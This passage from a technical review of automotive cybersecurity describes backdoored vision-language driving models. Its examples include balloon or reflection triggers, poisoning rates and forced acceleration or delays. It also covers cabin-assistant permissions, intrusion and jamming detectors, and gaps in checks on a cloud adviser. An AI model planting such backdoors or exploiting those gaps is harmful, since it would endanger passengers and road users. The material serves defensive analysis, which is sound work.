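Elsewhere, the paper gives the success rate for the balloon and acceleration with LLaVA as 83.3% instead of 89.5%, so differences of a few points mean little. With real photographs of three of the triggers, the success rates with LLaVA were between 65% and 92%. The highest was for 100 photographs of people holding a red balloon, where the model recommended sudden acceleration. The backdoor therefore worked with photographs of real objects as well as edited images, but the tests didn't involve a car, and a separate braking system might have overridden the model's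 recommendation.

Standard tests would probably miss the backdoor. On two general benchmarks of questions about images, LLaVA scored 79.83 and 63.28 before the attack, and no less than 79.55 and 62.87 afterwards. Driving tests might be more likely to reveal it. With a balloon as the trigger, the model wrongly recommended acceleration in 0.3% of real images that didn't contain the trigger. If a car consulted the model once a second, it would get an unexplained "accelerate suddenly" every five or six minutes on average, and a test driver would almost certainly notice. Some versions produced no false recommendations in 1,000 images, but at the same rate those images would cover only 17 minutes of driving.

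Further training can largely remove a backdoor. When Ni and colleagues trained LLaVA on another 3,000 clean images, the football trigger almost stopped working. They consider this defence unrealistic for a company that buys a finished model, because it takes about as much work as adapting a clean one. But a carmaker that already trains models on its own road data could easily supply 3,000 images. The researchers tested only the football trigger, and their attacker had not tried to make the backdoor survive further training.

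### Reflections that slow the model down

A backdoor can do harm even if every answer is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained models to delay their answers with a long, irrelevant introduction whenever a faint reflection appeared in the image. They created the reflections by overlaying a faint image of a car, bus, bicycle, motorbike, bird or person on the front camera's picture, as if a window had reflected it.

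They used recorded scenes from DriveLM and altered 10% of the training images. The introduction was either a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update. Depending on the reflected object, Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, produced the story for 0% to 22% of triggered images and the notice for 12% to 46%. LLaMA-Adapter, with 7 billion parameters, produced the story for 13% to 28% and the notice for 22% to 43%.

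The success rate depended strongly on how much of the training data the attacker altered. For LLaMA-Adapter, it changed as follows:

| Training images altered (%) | Success with bicycle reflection (%) | Success with car reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 to 43 | 22 to 24 |
| 15 | 63 | 51 |
| 20 | 71 | 61 |

The results for the two introductions are identical to two decimal places at 5%, 15% and 20%, but differ at 10%. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the figures are better evidence of the general rise than of any difference between the introductions. Also, 20% is a lot of data for an outsider to alter unnoticed, though a supplier who controls the training could do it easily.

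Liu and colleagues measured the length of the answers in words, so the delay has to be estimated. With the motorbike reflection and the funny story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The backdoor worked in only 28% of these images, so if the other answers kept their usual length, each affected answer gained about 186 words. At the speed that Parsa and colleagues estimate for a driving model on a 2025 server processor, the extra words would take roughly 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 21 metres. But a normal answer would already take more than 0.6 seconds, so no sensible designer would make emergency braking wait for the full answer.

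Capping the length of answers would limit the delay, but it could also cut off the useful part, which comes after the introduction. The car would then have to treat the answer as missing and use its fallback. Liu and colleagues suggest three defences, which they did not test: watching for unusually long output, removing reflections from images, and training on harmless reflections with normal answers.

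Reflections are common on real roads, so a reflection used as a backdoor trigger is hard to notice in a picture but also hard for the attacker to control. A backdoor trained on bicycle reflections also responded to motorbike reflections, and one trained on the front camera worked in 43% of cases with that camera and 37% with the rear camera. Reflections in ordinary shop windows might therefore activate such a backdoor during the maker's own tests.

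An attacker can reduce such accidents by requiring two triggers at once. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a second language, such as Chinese instead of English. The backdoor succeeded in an average of 87% of cases with the smaller version of the DriveVLM driving model and 90% with the larger. It almost never activated without both triggers. The models' scores on ordinary questions improved slightly on most measures, so a maker who checked only for a drop in quality would miss the backdoor. These tests, too, used images and text, with no driving. In a car sold where people speak the second language, one of the two triggers might be present on every trip.

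Similar results exist for models that output robot movements instead of words. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor, tested in simulation and on real robots, that makes a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor that takes over whole movement paths after an attacker alters only 1% of the training data. Neither study involved a car, but carmakers now use the same general type of model for driving.

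### What a cabin assistant may do

It might seem that a hacked or misled cabin assistant is harmless as long as it cannot reach the brakes. This is true of an assistant that only plays music, apart from the risk of distracting the driver. It is not true of one that can ask the driving system to pull over, because the driving system will then apply the brakes on its behalf. An assistant can also cause harm without any braking:

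| Permission | Possible harm | Rule that software could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Set the destination | The car drives to a place the attacker chose | Ask the passenger to confirm a change |
| Pull over | The car stops somewhere dangerous | Let the driving system choose the place or refuse |
| Unlock the doors | A stranger gets in | Refuse while moving, ask for confirmation when parked |
| Turn off lane assistance | The driver loses a safety function at speed | Require the physical control |
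| Read email and contacts | Private information leaks | Limit what the assistant can send out |

The permissions matter more than the wiring because a gateway can block a direct brake command but has to forward a request to stop.

*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can decide for themselves which requests to carry out. Each of its 202 scenarios included a spoken command, the speaker's role, the state of the car and the functions available. The model could carry out the command, refuse it, ask a question, ask for confirmation, leave it to the driver's own controls, treat it as an emergency or report that the function was unavailable. Carrying out the command was the correct decision in 41 scenarios and incorrect in the other 161.

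| Model | Correct decisions (%) | Commands wrongly carried out (of 161) | Acceptable commands refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1 | 2 | 0 |

The smallest model made fewer dangerous errors than the 8-billion-parameter one mainly because it refused so many commands. When given only general advice to be safe, it carried out no commands it shouldn't have, but it also refused all 41 acceptable ones. The three strongest models were clearly better, though too close to each other to rank. They were least reliable with commands that the driver should carry out by hand, such as turning off lane assistance at motorway speed. They chose correctly in 13 to 17 of the 20 such cases.

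Two or three errors in 161 would be tolerable for music, but not for door locks on a large fleet. The real rate could be higher or lower. Afroze and colleagues chose many borderline cases, which passengers would seldom produce, and wrote the correct answers by the same rules they gave the models. But they also assumed that the car had transcribed every command correctly and knew who was speaking, and an attacker would try to falsify those inputs. The researchers conclude that separate software should check permissions and the state of the car before any function runs. Such a check can keep the doors locked at 100 km/h no matter what text the model has received.

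Checking each action separately can miss an attack in which every action looks normal. Suppose an attacker makes the assistant set a new destination, stop there and unlock the doors. Changing the destination and stopping on arrival are ordinary, and unlocking a parked car is usually safe, but together these actions deliver the passenger to a stranger. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice-controlled AI agents, notes that the outcome can depend on a series of individually plausible actions. Asking the passenger to confirm the new destination would interrupt this series, provided that the attacker could not imitate the passenger.

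None of the attacks on real cars described above went through a language model. The Jeep attack predates such models, the portal flaws were in ordinary web software, and the Tesla tests targeted conventional code. There seems to be no publicly confirmed attack on a road vehicle through its language model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are difficult, because assistants that can control driving functions are new and a carmaker can repair a flaw without announcing it. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* concludes that researchers have not yet sufficiently evaluated attacks that begin with speech and end in a consequential real-world action.

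## How attacks are detected

Detecting an attack means distinguishing it from a fault or an unusual but genuine situation in time to act. Most detectors only compare incoming data with a description of normal behaviour and raise an alarm if the difference is large. An ambulance on the wrong side of the road, a worn wheel sensor and a forged V2X message could all set off such an alarm, though only the forged message is an attack.

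How quickly an attack must be detected depends on the response. Before a car pulls out, it has to recognize that a report of a clear oncoming lane may be false. A carmaker that suspects someone of misusing an employee's account can spend a day investigating, although this also gives the intruder another day to act.

### Four measures of a detector

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks. Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

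When attacks are rare, many of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 honest messages and one attack, and raises two alarms, one for the attack and one for an honest message. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but half its alarms are false.

Lowering the alarm threshold usually makes a detector more sensitive but causes more false alarms. Collecting more data before deciding can increase sensitivity and reduce false alarms, but it delays detection.

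### Ten attacks in ten million checks

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet's cars make 10 million checks a day, and 10 of these involve an attack. The detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to examine each alarm, one day's alarms would keep more than 100 people busy for eight hours.

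This detector is right in 99.9% of checks, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9999%, because only about one check in a million involves an attack. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

Adding a second check can help more than choosing a better threshold. Suppose the second check performs as well as the first, and the system raises an alarm only if both detect an attack. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely, the second check removes 99.9% of the false alarms but only 10% of the true ones.

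| Arrangement | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Two independent checks | 8.1 | 10 | 45 |
| Two checks, with 1% of the first check's false alarms always fooling the second | About 8 | About 110 | 7 |
| Two checks that always make the same errors | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

Even a small overlap in what causes two checks to fail removes most of the benefit of combining them. If an image filter such as NutVLM and a language model use the same camera, dirt on the lens can make both fail, and an attacker who falsifies the camera's view may get past both. Comparing satellite position with wheel speed uses more independent evidence, because the two measurements depend on different physical processes.

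### Jamming, tunnels and crowded cells

*The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks* (Xu, Trappe and colleagues, 2005) showed why one measurement is not enough to recognise jamming. The experiments used small sensor radios, not vehicles. Average signal strength could not distinguish a constant jammer from a busy legitimate transmitter, because both filled the channel with energy. The packet delivery ratio, the share of sent packets that arrive, worked better. It stayed at about 78% under heavy congestion, while all four types of jammer tested could push it close to zero. But it also drops to zero when the sender's battery dies or the sender moves out of range.

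Combining signal strength with packet delivery resolved most of these cases. A weak signal explains why few packets arrive, but if few arrive despite a strong signal, there must be another cause. All four jammers that Xu and colleagues tested produced this mismatch.

The same reasoning helps a car that loses its connection:

| Situation | Radio energy at the receiver | Packets | Further clue |
|---|---|---|---|
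| Tunnel | Low | Few arrive | The map shows a tunnel |
| Crowded cell | High | Most arrive, many late | The base station is serving many devices |
| Strong jamming | High | Few arrive | Other cars nearby have the same problem |
| Weak jamming | Slightly raised | Most arrive, many late | The base station is serving few devices |

A car can mistake weak jamming for a crowded cell. Its V2X radio can measure the channel busy ratio, which *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) defines as the percentage of time the radio senses other transmissions, but either honest cars or an attacker could cause a high ratio. *RF Jamming Classification using Relative Speed Estimation in Vehicular Wireless Networks* (2018) adds changes in relative speed as a clue. A jammer that follows its target would have a relative speed near zero, unlike a faulty amplifier on the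 roof of a building.

A satellite receiver's amplification level can help distinguish jamming from signal loss in a tunnel. The receiver adjusts its amplification to compensate for changes in total incoming power, so it turns the amplification down when a jammer adds power. In a tunnel, the satellite signals disappear but no jammer adds power, so the amplification should change little.

Kazim, Darwich and Marais (2026) tested two jamming detectors with satellite signals recorded on a French railway line, in *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density*. They replayed the recording into a commercial receiver and added seven bursts of interference, each stronger than the last. The detector that monitored amplification detected all seven bursts, while the one that monitored the signal-to-noise ratio missed the two weakest.

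Kazim and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 23% for the signal-to-noise detector. But this rate, the detection rate of 76.5% and the missed-detection rate of 0.5% add up to 100%, so the 23% may be closer to the share of alarms that were false. The researchers think most of these false alarms came in the seconds after a burst, while the receiver was recovering. If so, the alarms were ending late, which is less of a nuisance than sounding without a cause. The amplification detector's reported false-alarm rate of zero means little, because the researchers used the detector's own response as the reference.

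*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports that there is no generally accepted threshold for satellite jamming and that receiver makers use different criteria. It also notes that cheap receivers may react to transmissions on neighbouring frequencies. Measuring both received power and satellite signal strength helps to separate jamming from spoofing, since a spoofer adds power but can leave the apparent satellite signals strong.

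*Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for 5G links that raises an alarm when the share of failed data blocks among the last N passes a threshold. In an over-the-air laboratory test, failures rose from almost none to about 20%, and the alarms closely matched the disturbed periods. However, the researchers imitated jamming by rapidly weakening and restoring the signal, so the detector might react the same way to an ordinary obstruction that comes and goes quickly. They report no false-alarm rate.

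A false alarm in this system does little harm, because the base station responds only by switching to slower, more robust coding. An operator can therefore accept many more false alarms than if each one stopped a car. In a separate test with emulated radio conditions, the switch to this coding increased the share of blocks that arrived at the first attempt from 62% to 94%.

The window length N, measured in blocks, determines how quickly the detector reacts. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) found that a longer window gives fewer false alarms but is worse at catching short jamming. Suppose 2% of blocks normally fail and the detector raises an alarm when more than 10% of the blocks in a window fail. With a window of 20 blocks, about 0.7% of windows trigger a false alarm. With 200 blocks, false alarms almost never happen, but a burst that destroys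 ten blocks raises the failure rate only to about 7%, so the detector misses it.

### Intrusions on the CAN bus

CAN messages carry no proof of their sender, so a detector has to look for signs of an intruder in the messages' timing, their content or the electrical properties of the signal.

Message timing is the simplest evidence of an attack. Control units send many of their messages at regular intervals, so extra messages between the expected ones suggest that someone is injecting them. An attacker can avoid this by silencing the real unit and sending false messages at the same intervals, which security researchers call a masquerade attack. The content of the messages can expose a masquerade if, for example, one wheel's reported speed no longer agrees with the other three. The detector needs to learn these relationships from data because carmakers usually keep confidential how the messages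 encode their data.

*Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes the third method, fingerprinting, which uses small differences in voltage and signal timing together with the message content. If a message that normally comes from the brake unit has the entertainment unit's electrical pattern, something is wrong.

| Attack | Timing | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of messages | Reveals it | May reveal it | May reveal it |
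| False messages among the real ones | Usually reveals it | Reveals implausible values | Reveals a different sender |
| Masquerade by another unit | Reveals little | Reveals implausible values | Reveals a different sender |
| Hacked unit sending false values in its own messages | Reveals little | Reveals implausible values | Reveals nothing |

A hacked driving computer belongs in the last row of the table. Its commands have the correct timing and fingerprint, so plausible but dangerous values may pass all three checks.

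Published detection scores are often close to perfect, but they depend heavily on the test data. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) compared five detectors on seven public datasets. One of the detectors learns which vehicle states normally occur together. Its F1 score was 89% on a Renault Clio and 30% on an Opel Astra, although the attacks were the same. The difference probably came from the cars' normal network traffic.

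F1 can also make a detector look better than it is. On data from a Kia Soul, the same detector had an F1 of almost 80%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on attacks and on normal traffic, was 50%, no better than chance. A detector that raised an alarm for every case would get the same results if about two-thirds of the cases were attacks. Across the datasets, three of the detectors did best on floods, with an F1 of up to 94%, but none of the three scored above 14% on attacks that silence a unit.

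Some datasets make attacks too easy to detect. In a widely used set from a Hyundai Sonata, the researchers recorded the attacks while the car stood still and the normal traffic while it was driving, so a detector could score well just by recognising when the car was parked. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) gives another example: detectors that look for identifiers absent from normal traffic. These become unreliable when an attacker reuses ordinary identifiers.

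*CANMentor*, a study from Jinan and Xidian universities (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that combines a small detector in the car with a language model in the cloud. The detector examines 64 messages at a time, and the car sends cases the detector can't classify confidently to the cloud model. The car alters the data before sending it to protect privacy, and uses the answer only if it arrives in time. The detector later learns from all the answers, including the late ones.

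In the uncertain cases, the small detector was right 55% to 58% of the time and the cloud model 96% to 97%. The small detector took 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip. Altering the data took another 3 to 4 milliseconds and the cloud model another 27 to 34, not counting network delay. Because the cloud model depends on a network connection, a jammer could block its check while the small detector kept working.

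The detector can also be confidently wrong about attacks that were rare in its training data. CANMentor's only safeguard against this is to send a random 0.5% of the confident cases to the cloud. One simulated car had two training examples of false engine-temperature attacks and caught less than 1% of them in testing. After learning from the cloud model, it caught 73% to 90%.

Liu and colleagues used the Hyundai data and ROAD, a set of recordings from one real vehicle, made mostly on a test stand. The five "cars" in each test are different samples of the same vehicle's data. When they trained the smallest cloud model on the Hyundai data and tested it on the ROAD vehicle, it was only 64% accurate and labelled 37% of normal traffic as an attack. Conventional models of up to about the same size were 50% accurate.

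False alarms would be a problem even on familiar data. The best retrained detector on ROAD labelled 0.23% of normal cases as attacks. At one check a second, this would mean about eight false alarms per hour of driving.

### Language models as detectors

A language model might help with cases that require understanding a scene, such as a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested this in *WIP* (2025) with AutoSec-X, a set of 40 short written scenarios. OpenAI's o1 model generated the scenarios from sections of the US manual on traffic signs, and half of them broke the manual's rules. The researchers had nine other models classify each scenario as consistent or inconsistent and explain why.

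Accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 92.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate, but their results table lists it at 87.5%. The two Gemini models differ by only two scenarios out of 40, too few to rank one above the other.

The paper reports neither sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate. The best model made three errors, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 15% if all three were false alarms, or a sensitivity of 85% if all three were missed attacks. Either would be a serious weakness on a road where nearly every sign is genuine.

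The test also treats breaking the rules as an attack, although a highway crew can put a genuine sign in the wrong place and an attacker can put a stolen one where it looks right. One case labelled as an attack is a school-zone sign with its beacon off at night, which seems to be normal operation. AutoSec-X therefore tests whether a model can find inconsistencies in a description, which is useful but not the same as recognising an attacker. The models received no camera images.

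In *MistralBSM*, Hamhoum and Cherkaoui (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to decide from a series of V2X messages whether a vehicle was behaving normally. The messages came from a traffic simulation and contained positions, speeds and headings. The attacks included frozen positions, false sudden stops, replayed messages and message floods.

| Messages examined | Accuracy (%) |
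|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 97 |
| 50 | 98 |
| 100 | 98 |

A longer series of messages improves detection but also delays it. If a car sends ten messages a second, collecting 100 takes ten seconds before the model can start. Processing time, measured on an A100 data-centre processor, also rose with the number of messages. Fifty messages would give the same accuracy as 100 and take five seconds to collect, while ten would take one second.

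The test data contained equal numbers of normal and misbehaving vehicles. With 98% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, about 98% of alarms in such a mixture are real. If only one vehicle in 1,000 misbehaved, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real.

Hamhoum and Cherkaoui intend for a roadside unit to group messages by the sender's pseudonym, but they grouped their test data by the simulator's sender ID. A real car that changed its pseudonym would interrupt its series of messages, and one that used several pseudonyms at once would split it. They compared Mistral only with other language models, so they did not show that this task needs a language model. Simple software can detect when a car keeps reporting the same position while also reporting that it is moving.

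The three systems have very different tasks and delays:

| Study | Task | Accuracy (%) | Time before an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | Find inconsistent signs in written scenarios | 50 to 92.5 | Not reported; meant for use after the drive |
| Hamhoum and Cherkaoui | Recognise misbehaving vehicles in simulated V2X messages | 94.5 to 98 | Time to collect 10 to 100 messages, plus processing |
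| Liu and colleagues | Judge doubtful CAN data from real cars | 96 to 97 | About 31 to 38 ms, plus the network |

The system with the shortest delay uses a model that chooses among a few labels without writing an explanation. HUDSON and the checks in SafeCoop, which generate text, took between 0.7 and 12 seconds. Most of these models date from 2023 to 2025. Newer ones would probably score higher, but even if they did better on balanced data, they would still need testing at realistic attack rates.

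### During the drive and afterwards

Checks made during a drive can use only past data and often have to finish within a fraction of a second. Later analysis of the logs can also use data recorded after the event. If one car braked for a stop sign that did not appear in the data of the next 50 cars to pass, an analyst can use those later records as evidence that the sign was false.

Later analysis can also use slower models and human judgment, so it suits decisions that need strong evidence, such as withdrawing a vehicle's certificates. In the system Fernandez and colleagues designed for this purpose, the car sends descriptions of signs, lanes and speed to a server, where the language model examines them offline. A ten-second delay does not matter there, but the analysis can only prevent a repeat of the attack.

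*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* notes that the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, R155, and the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 now treat intrusion detection as an essential control. Fernandez and colleagues write that such rules also emphasise keeping security logs.

An attacker who controls a car's driving computer may be able to delete or invent log entries. Sending copies to a server immediately protects the entries made before the attacker took control, but a jammed car has to store its copies until it reconnects.

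### Patterns across a fleet

Some attacks look normal in each affected car's own data. If an intruder on a carmaker's server unlocks 400 cars in an hour, each car receives one valid command. Only the server's records show that all 400 commands came from the same account. Similarly, a hacked cloud adviser might give each car a plausible recommendation, but comparing its advice across cars would show that it was repeatedly wrong about one junction.

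Location also helps distinguish jamming from ordinary signal loss. A tunnel interrupts every car's connection at the same place each day, while a jammer in a van causes new interruptions that move with it. In V2X, the use of one certificate in two distant towns at the same moment suggests that someone copied its key. A central authority could notice this, but the cars in either town could not on their own.

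Several reports of the same problem are stronger evidence than one, provided the reports are independent. Suppose a car raises a false alarm about a sign once in 1,000 passes. If ten of the 50 cars that pass a particular sign raise an alarm, chance is not a reasonable explanation. But if all 50 run the same model, an unusual but genuine sign could confuse them all. Either way, the agreement shows that the cause is at the roadside and not in one car's sensors, so someone should inspect the sign.

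A sudden rise in requests can be as informative as an alarm. Waymo's alert for unusual numbers of confirmation requests would go off during either a blackout or an attack on traffic lights, and the operator needs to know quickly about both. Using language models to connect alerts from many cars is still mostly a proposal, and Liu and colleagues list it among the next steps for CANMentor.

Central monitoring also gives attackers a new target. Someone who took over the monitoring server could suppress alarms from the whole fleet, and a hacked car could send false reports to get an uncompromised one excluded. In the design by Hamhoum and Cherkaoui, the roadside unit therefore only reports a suspect vehicle, and a separate authority verifies the report before revoking the vehicle's access.

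## How a vehicle and its operator respond

After an alarm, a vehicle may have only a second or two to avoid harm, so its responses have to work before the cause is known. Its operator may need days to find and remove the cause.

| Time available | Response | Who carries it out | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Reject one recommendation or message | The car | The same source can send another |
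| Seconds | Slow down and drive with onboard systems only | The car | Functions that need the server |
| Seconds to minutes | Stop in a stable state | The car | A stationary car, perhaps in traffic |
| Minutes to hours | Take a server off the network, suspend the service | The operator | Cars already on the road |
| Hours to days | Withdraw keys and certificates | The operator or a certificate authority | The flaw that let the attacker in |
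| Days to months | Repair, test and restore | The maker and the operator | Flaws nobody has found |

The responses also require different strengths of evidence. A car can reject a recommendation on weak evidence, because if it is wrong it can ask for another a few seconds later. An authority needs stronger evidence to withdraw a car's certificates, because if it is wrong, other cars will ignore that car's warnings until someone corrects the error.

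### An adviser without access to the controls

A carmaker can limit the harm from a language model's bad advice, even before anyone detects an attack, by restricting what the model can decide. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built in the CARLA simulator. The system uses one language model in the car and another in the cloud, and neither can set the steering, throttle or brakes.

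The onboard model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, processes short clips from the front camera. It outputs whether the path is clear, the type of hazard, how the hazard is moving and a confidence level. A small object detector checks whether a road user is in the car's planned lane or only near it. Fixed rules then convert these findings into "proceed", "slow" or "stop". An approaching or crossing hazard in the lane means stop, and an uncertain one means slow. After stopping for something it has seen, the car drives on only after three clear observations in a row.

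The cloud adviser is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The car consults it at the start of the trip and whenever the onboard findings become more urgent, as well as every three seconds while a hazard persists and every ten seconds otherwise. Each time, the car sends three camera images, its speed and acceleration, the onboard findings and a list of the lane changes the road currently allows. The adviser returns a manoeuvre, a confidence value, a validity period, a short explanation and sometimes a target speed.

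### One lane change through the checks

This example uses invented numbers but follows the rules of Ma and colleagues. Cones close the right-hand of two lanes running in the same direction. The onboard model reports a blocked lane, so the car slows down and immediately queries the adviser, which recommends moving left.

| Check | Rule | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | At least 0.60 | 0.80 | Passes |
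| Age | At most 5 seconds, or less if the adviser set a shorter period | 2 seconds old, valid for 4 | Passes |
| Lane | Exists and runs in the same direction | Left lane, same direction | Passes |
| Gap ahead | At least 20 metres | 35 metres | Passes |
| Gap behind | At least 10 metres | 14 metres | Passes |

The car then changes lanes at no more than 4 metres per second (14 km/h) and ends the manoeuvre within eight seconds. It continues even if the advice expires on the way. A car that stopped halfway would block both lanes. The onboard "stop" cancels the manoeuvre if a person walks into the car's path, but the cones do not cancel it because they are the reason for the lane change.

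Advice about anything other than a lane change expires within two seconds. Lane-change advice can probably be older because the car measures the gaps again just before it moves. The car abandons a request if no reply arrives within five seconds.

Automatic emergency braking engages fully when an obstacle is within 5 metres or less than 1.5 seconds away, regardless of either model's recommendation.

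These limits would rule out the manoeuvre at the roadworks described earlier, where the only way past the cones is the oncoming lane. The lane check would reject it however good the adviser's reasons. The car would have to wait for a person to help, unless the maker gave the adviser more authority and accepted the added risk.

### 120 runs with a perfect emergency brake

Ma and colleagues compared three systems on a clear road, beside a vehicle in the next lane, behind a stationary obstacle and at a lane closure. Each system drove each scenario ten times, for a total of 120 closed-loop runs of 30 seconds each. The cruising speed was 11 metres per second (40 km/h).

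| System | Tasks completed (of 40) | Completed without emergency braking | Runs with emergency braking | Collisions | Cloud requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard only | 30 | 24 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud about every 3 seconds, no onboard language model | 40 | 29 | 11 | 0 | 399 |
| Onboard model, with cloud requests based on its findings | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 183 |

The onboard-only system failed all ten lane-closure runs but completed all its other runs. At the closures, it stopped before the cones and stayed there. Without the adviser, it could slow down or stop, but nothing on board could propose a lane change. Of the three systems, it comes closest to a car whose cloud connection is jammed for a whole trip.

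The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. A system that crashes in 7% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 40 without a crash. More importantly, the emergency brake used the simulator's true positions for every object, so a dirty lens or a false lidar reading could not affect it. The lane checks also used the simulator's geometry. The scenarios included no pedestrians, traffic lights, dense traffic or bad weather, and the researchers had used half of the runs while developing the system.

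The braking thresholds would also need changing for faster roads. At 11 metres per second, a car that begins braking 1.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle has 16.5 metres in which to stop, and needs less than 9 if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, it has 45 metres but needs 64, and would hit the obstacle at about 59 km/h.

The difference in emergency braking is also hard to interpret. The researchers did not count braking as an emergency if the onboard or cloud decision had already ordered equally hard braking. The count therefore depends on which part of the system braked as well as on how often the car got into danger.

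### Slow and lossy connections

In another 120 runs, Ma and colleagues made the lane closure appear only after five seconds and used software to disturb the connection. Each figure for completed tasks is out of 20 runs.

| Connection | Completed, cloud every 3 s | Completed, onboard and cloud | Emergency braking, cloud every 3 s | Emergency braking, onboard and cloud | Average time to change lanes (s) |
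|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 18 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 and 7.4 |
| 500 ms delay | 16 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 6.0 and 8.8 |
| 1,000 ms delay and 10% loss | 13 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 7.5 and 11.2 |

(The times are in the same order, and the delays varied randomly around the values given.)

Both systems completed 47 of 60 runs, but their failures differed. All 13 failures of the system without an onboard language model ended in emergency braking before the car had changed lanes. In nine of the other system's 13 failures, the car had completed most or all of the lane change but did not get past the closure in time, often because the onboard model's "stop" instruction remained in effect. The onboard model reduced the car's reliance on last-moment braking, but its cautious instructions also kept the car waiting after the way was clear.

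Each group had only 20 runs, and the models' answers varied from run to run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues also used random disturbances and did not test any attack. An attacker who could watch the car might delay only the replies that mattered, such as those sent at a lane closure.

### False advice that the checks would let through

The rules are precise enough to work out how they would treat a hacked adviser.

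| False advice | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move into the oncoming lane | Rejected | Wrong direction |
| Move left when a car is alongside | Rejected | Gap too small |
| Move into an empty lane for no reason | Accepted | Nothing checks the need for it |
| Move left in front of a fast car 12 metres behind | Accepted | The rule measures distance, not speed |
| Stop on a clear road | Accepted for up to 2 seconds | Nothing requires a visible hazard |
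| Drive on towards a worker the onboard model has missed | Accepted | Only emergency braking remains |

The clearest gap in the rules is their handling of the fast car. If it travels at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and the car changing lanes travels at 4, it closes the 12 metres between them in 1.2 seconds unless someone brakes. A rule based on the time until the vehicles meet would cover this case.

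On a clear road, the car consults the adviser only every ten seconds and "stop" advice expires after two, so a hacked server sending false "stop" advice could influence the car for at most a fifth of the time. But two seconds of firm braking are enough to stop a car travelling at 11 metres per second. To prevent sudden stops based on the server's advice alone, a maker could require onboard evidence of a hazard before the car brakes hard, and let it slow gently otherwise.

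The confidence check offers almost no protection against an attacker, because the adviser supplies its own confidence value and a hacked server can set it to 0.95. The check filters out low-confidence advice from an uncompromised model, but even then its value is uncertain, because Ma and colleagues did not test how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The age check has a similar weakness if the car relies on a time supplied by the server, but not if the car measures age from when it sent its request.

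An attack on the car's camera could stop both models from helping. If a patch hides the lane closure from the onboard model, the car doesn't slow down, and nothing prompts it to consult the adviser before its next regular request, up to ten seconds later. At 11 metres per second, it could travel 110 metres in that time.

### Minimal risk conditions

When a car cannot safely continue its trip, it should reach a stopped or otherwise stable state, called a minimal risk condition or, in the UN's rules, a "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance on those rules, as summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights. The car might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway before stopping, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

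The minimal risk manoeuvre is the drive that leads to this state, and it can take minutes if the nearest safe place is far away. Emergency braking, by contrast, is meant to avoid a collision, and the car may drive on afterwards. A robotaxi that waits at a junction for a remote worker's answer, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout, is stationary but may not have ended its trip.

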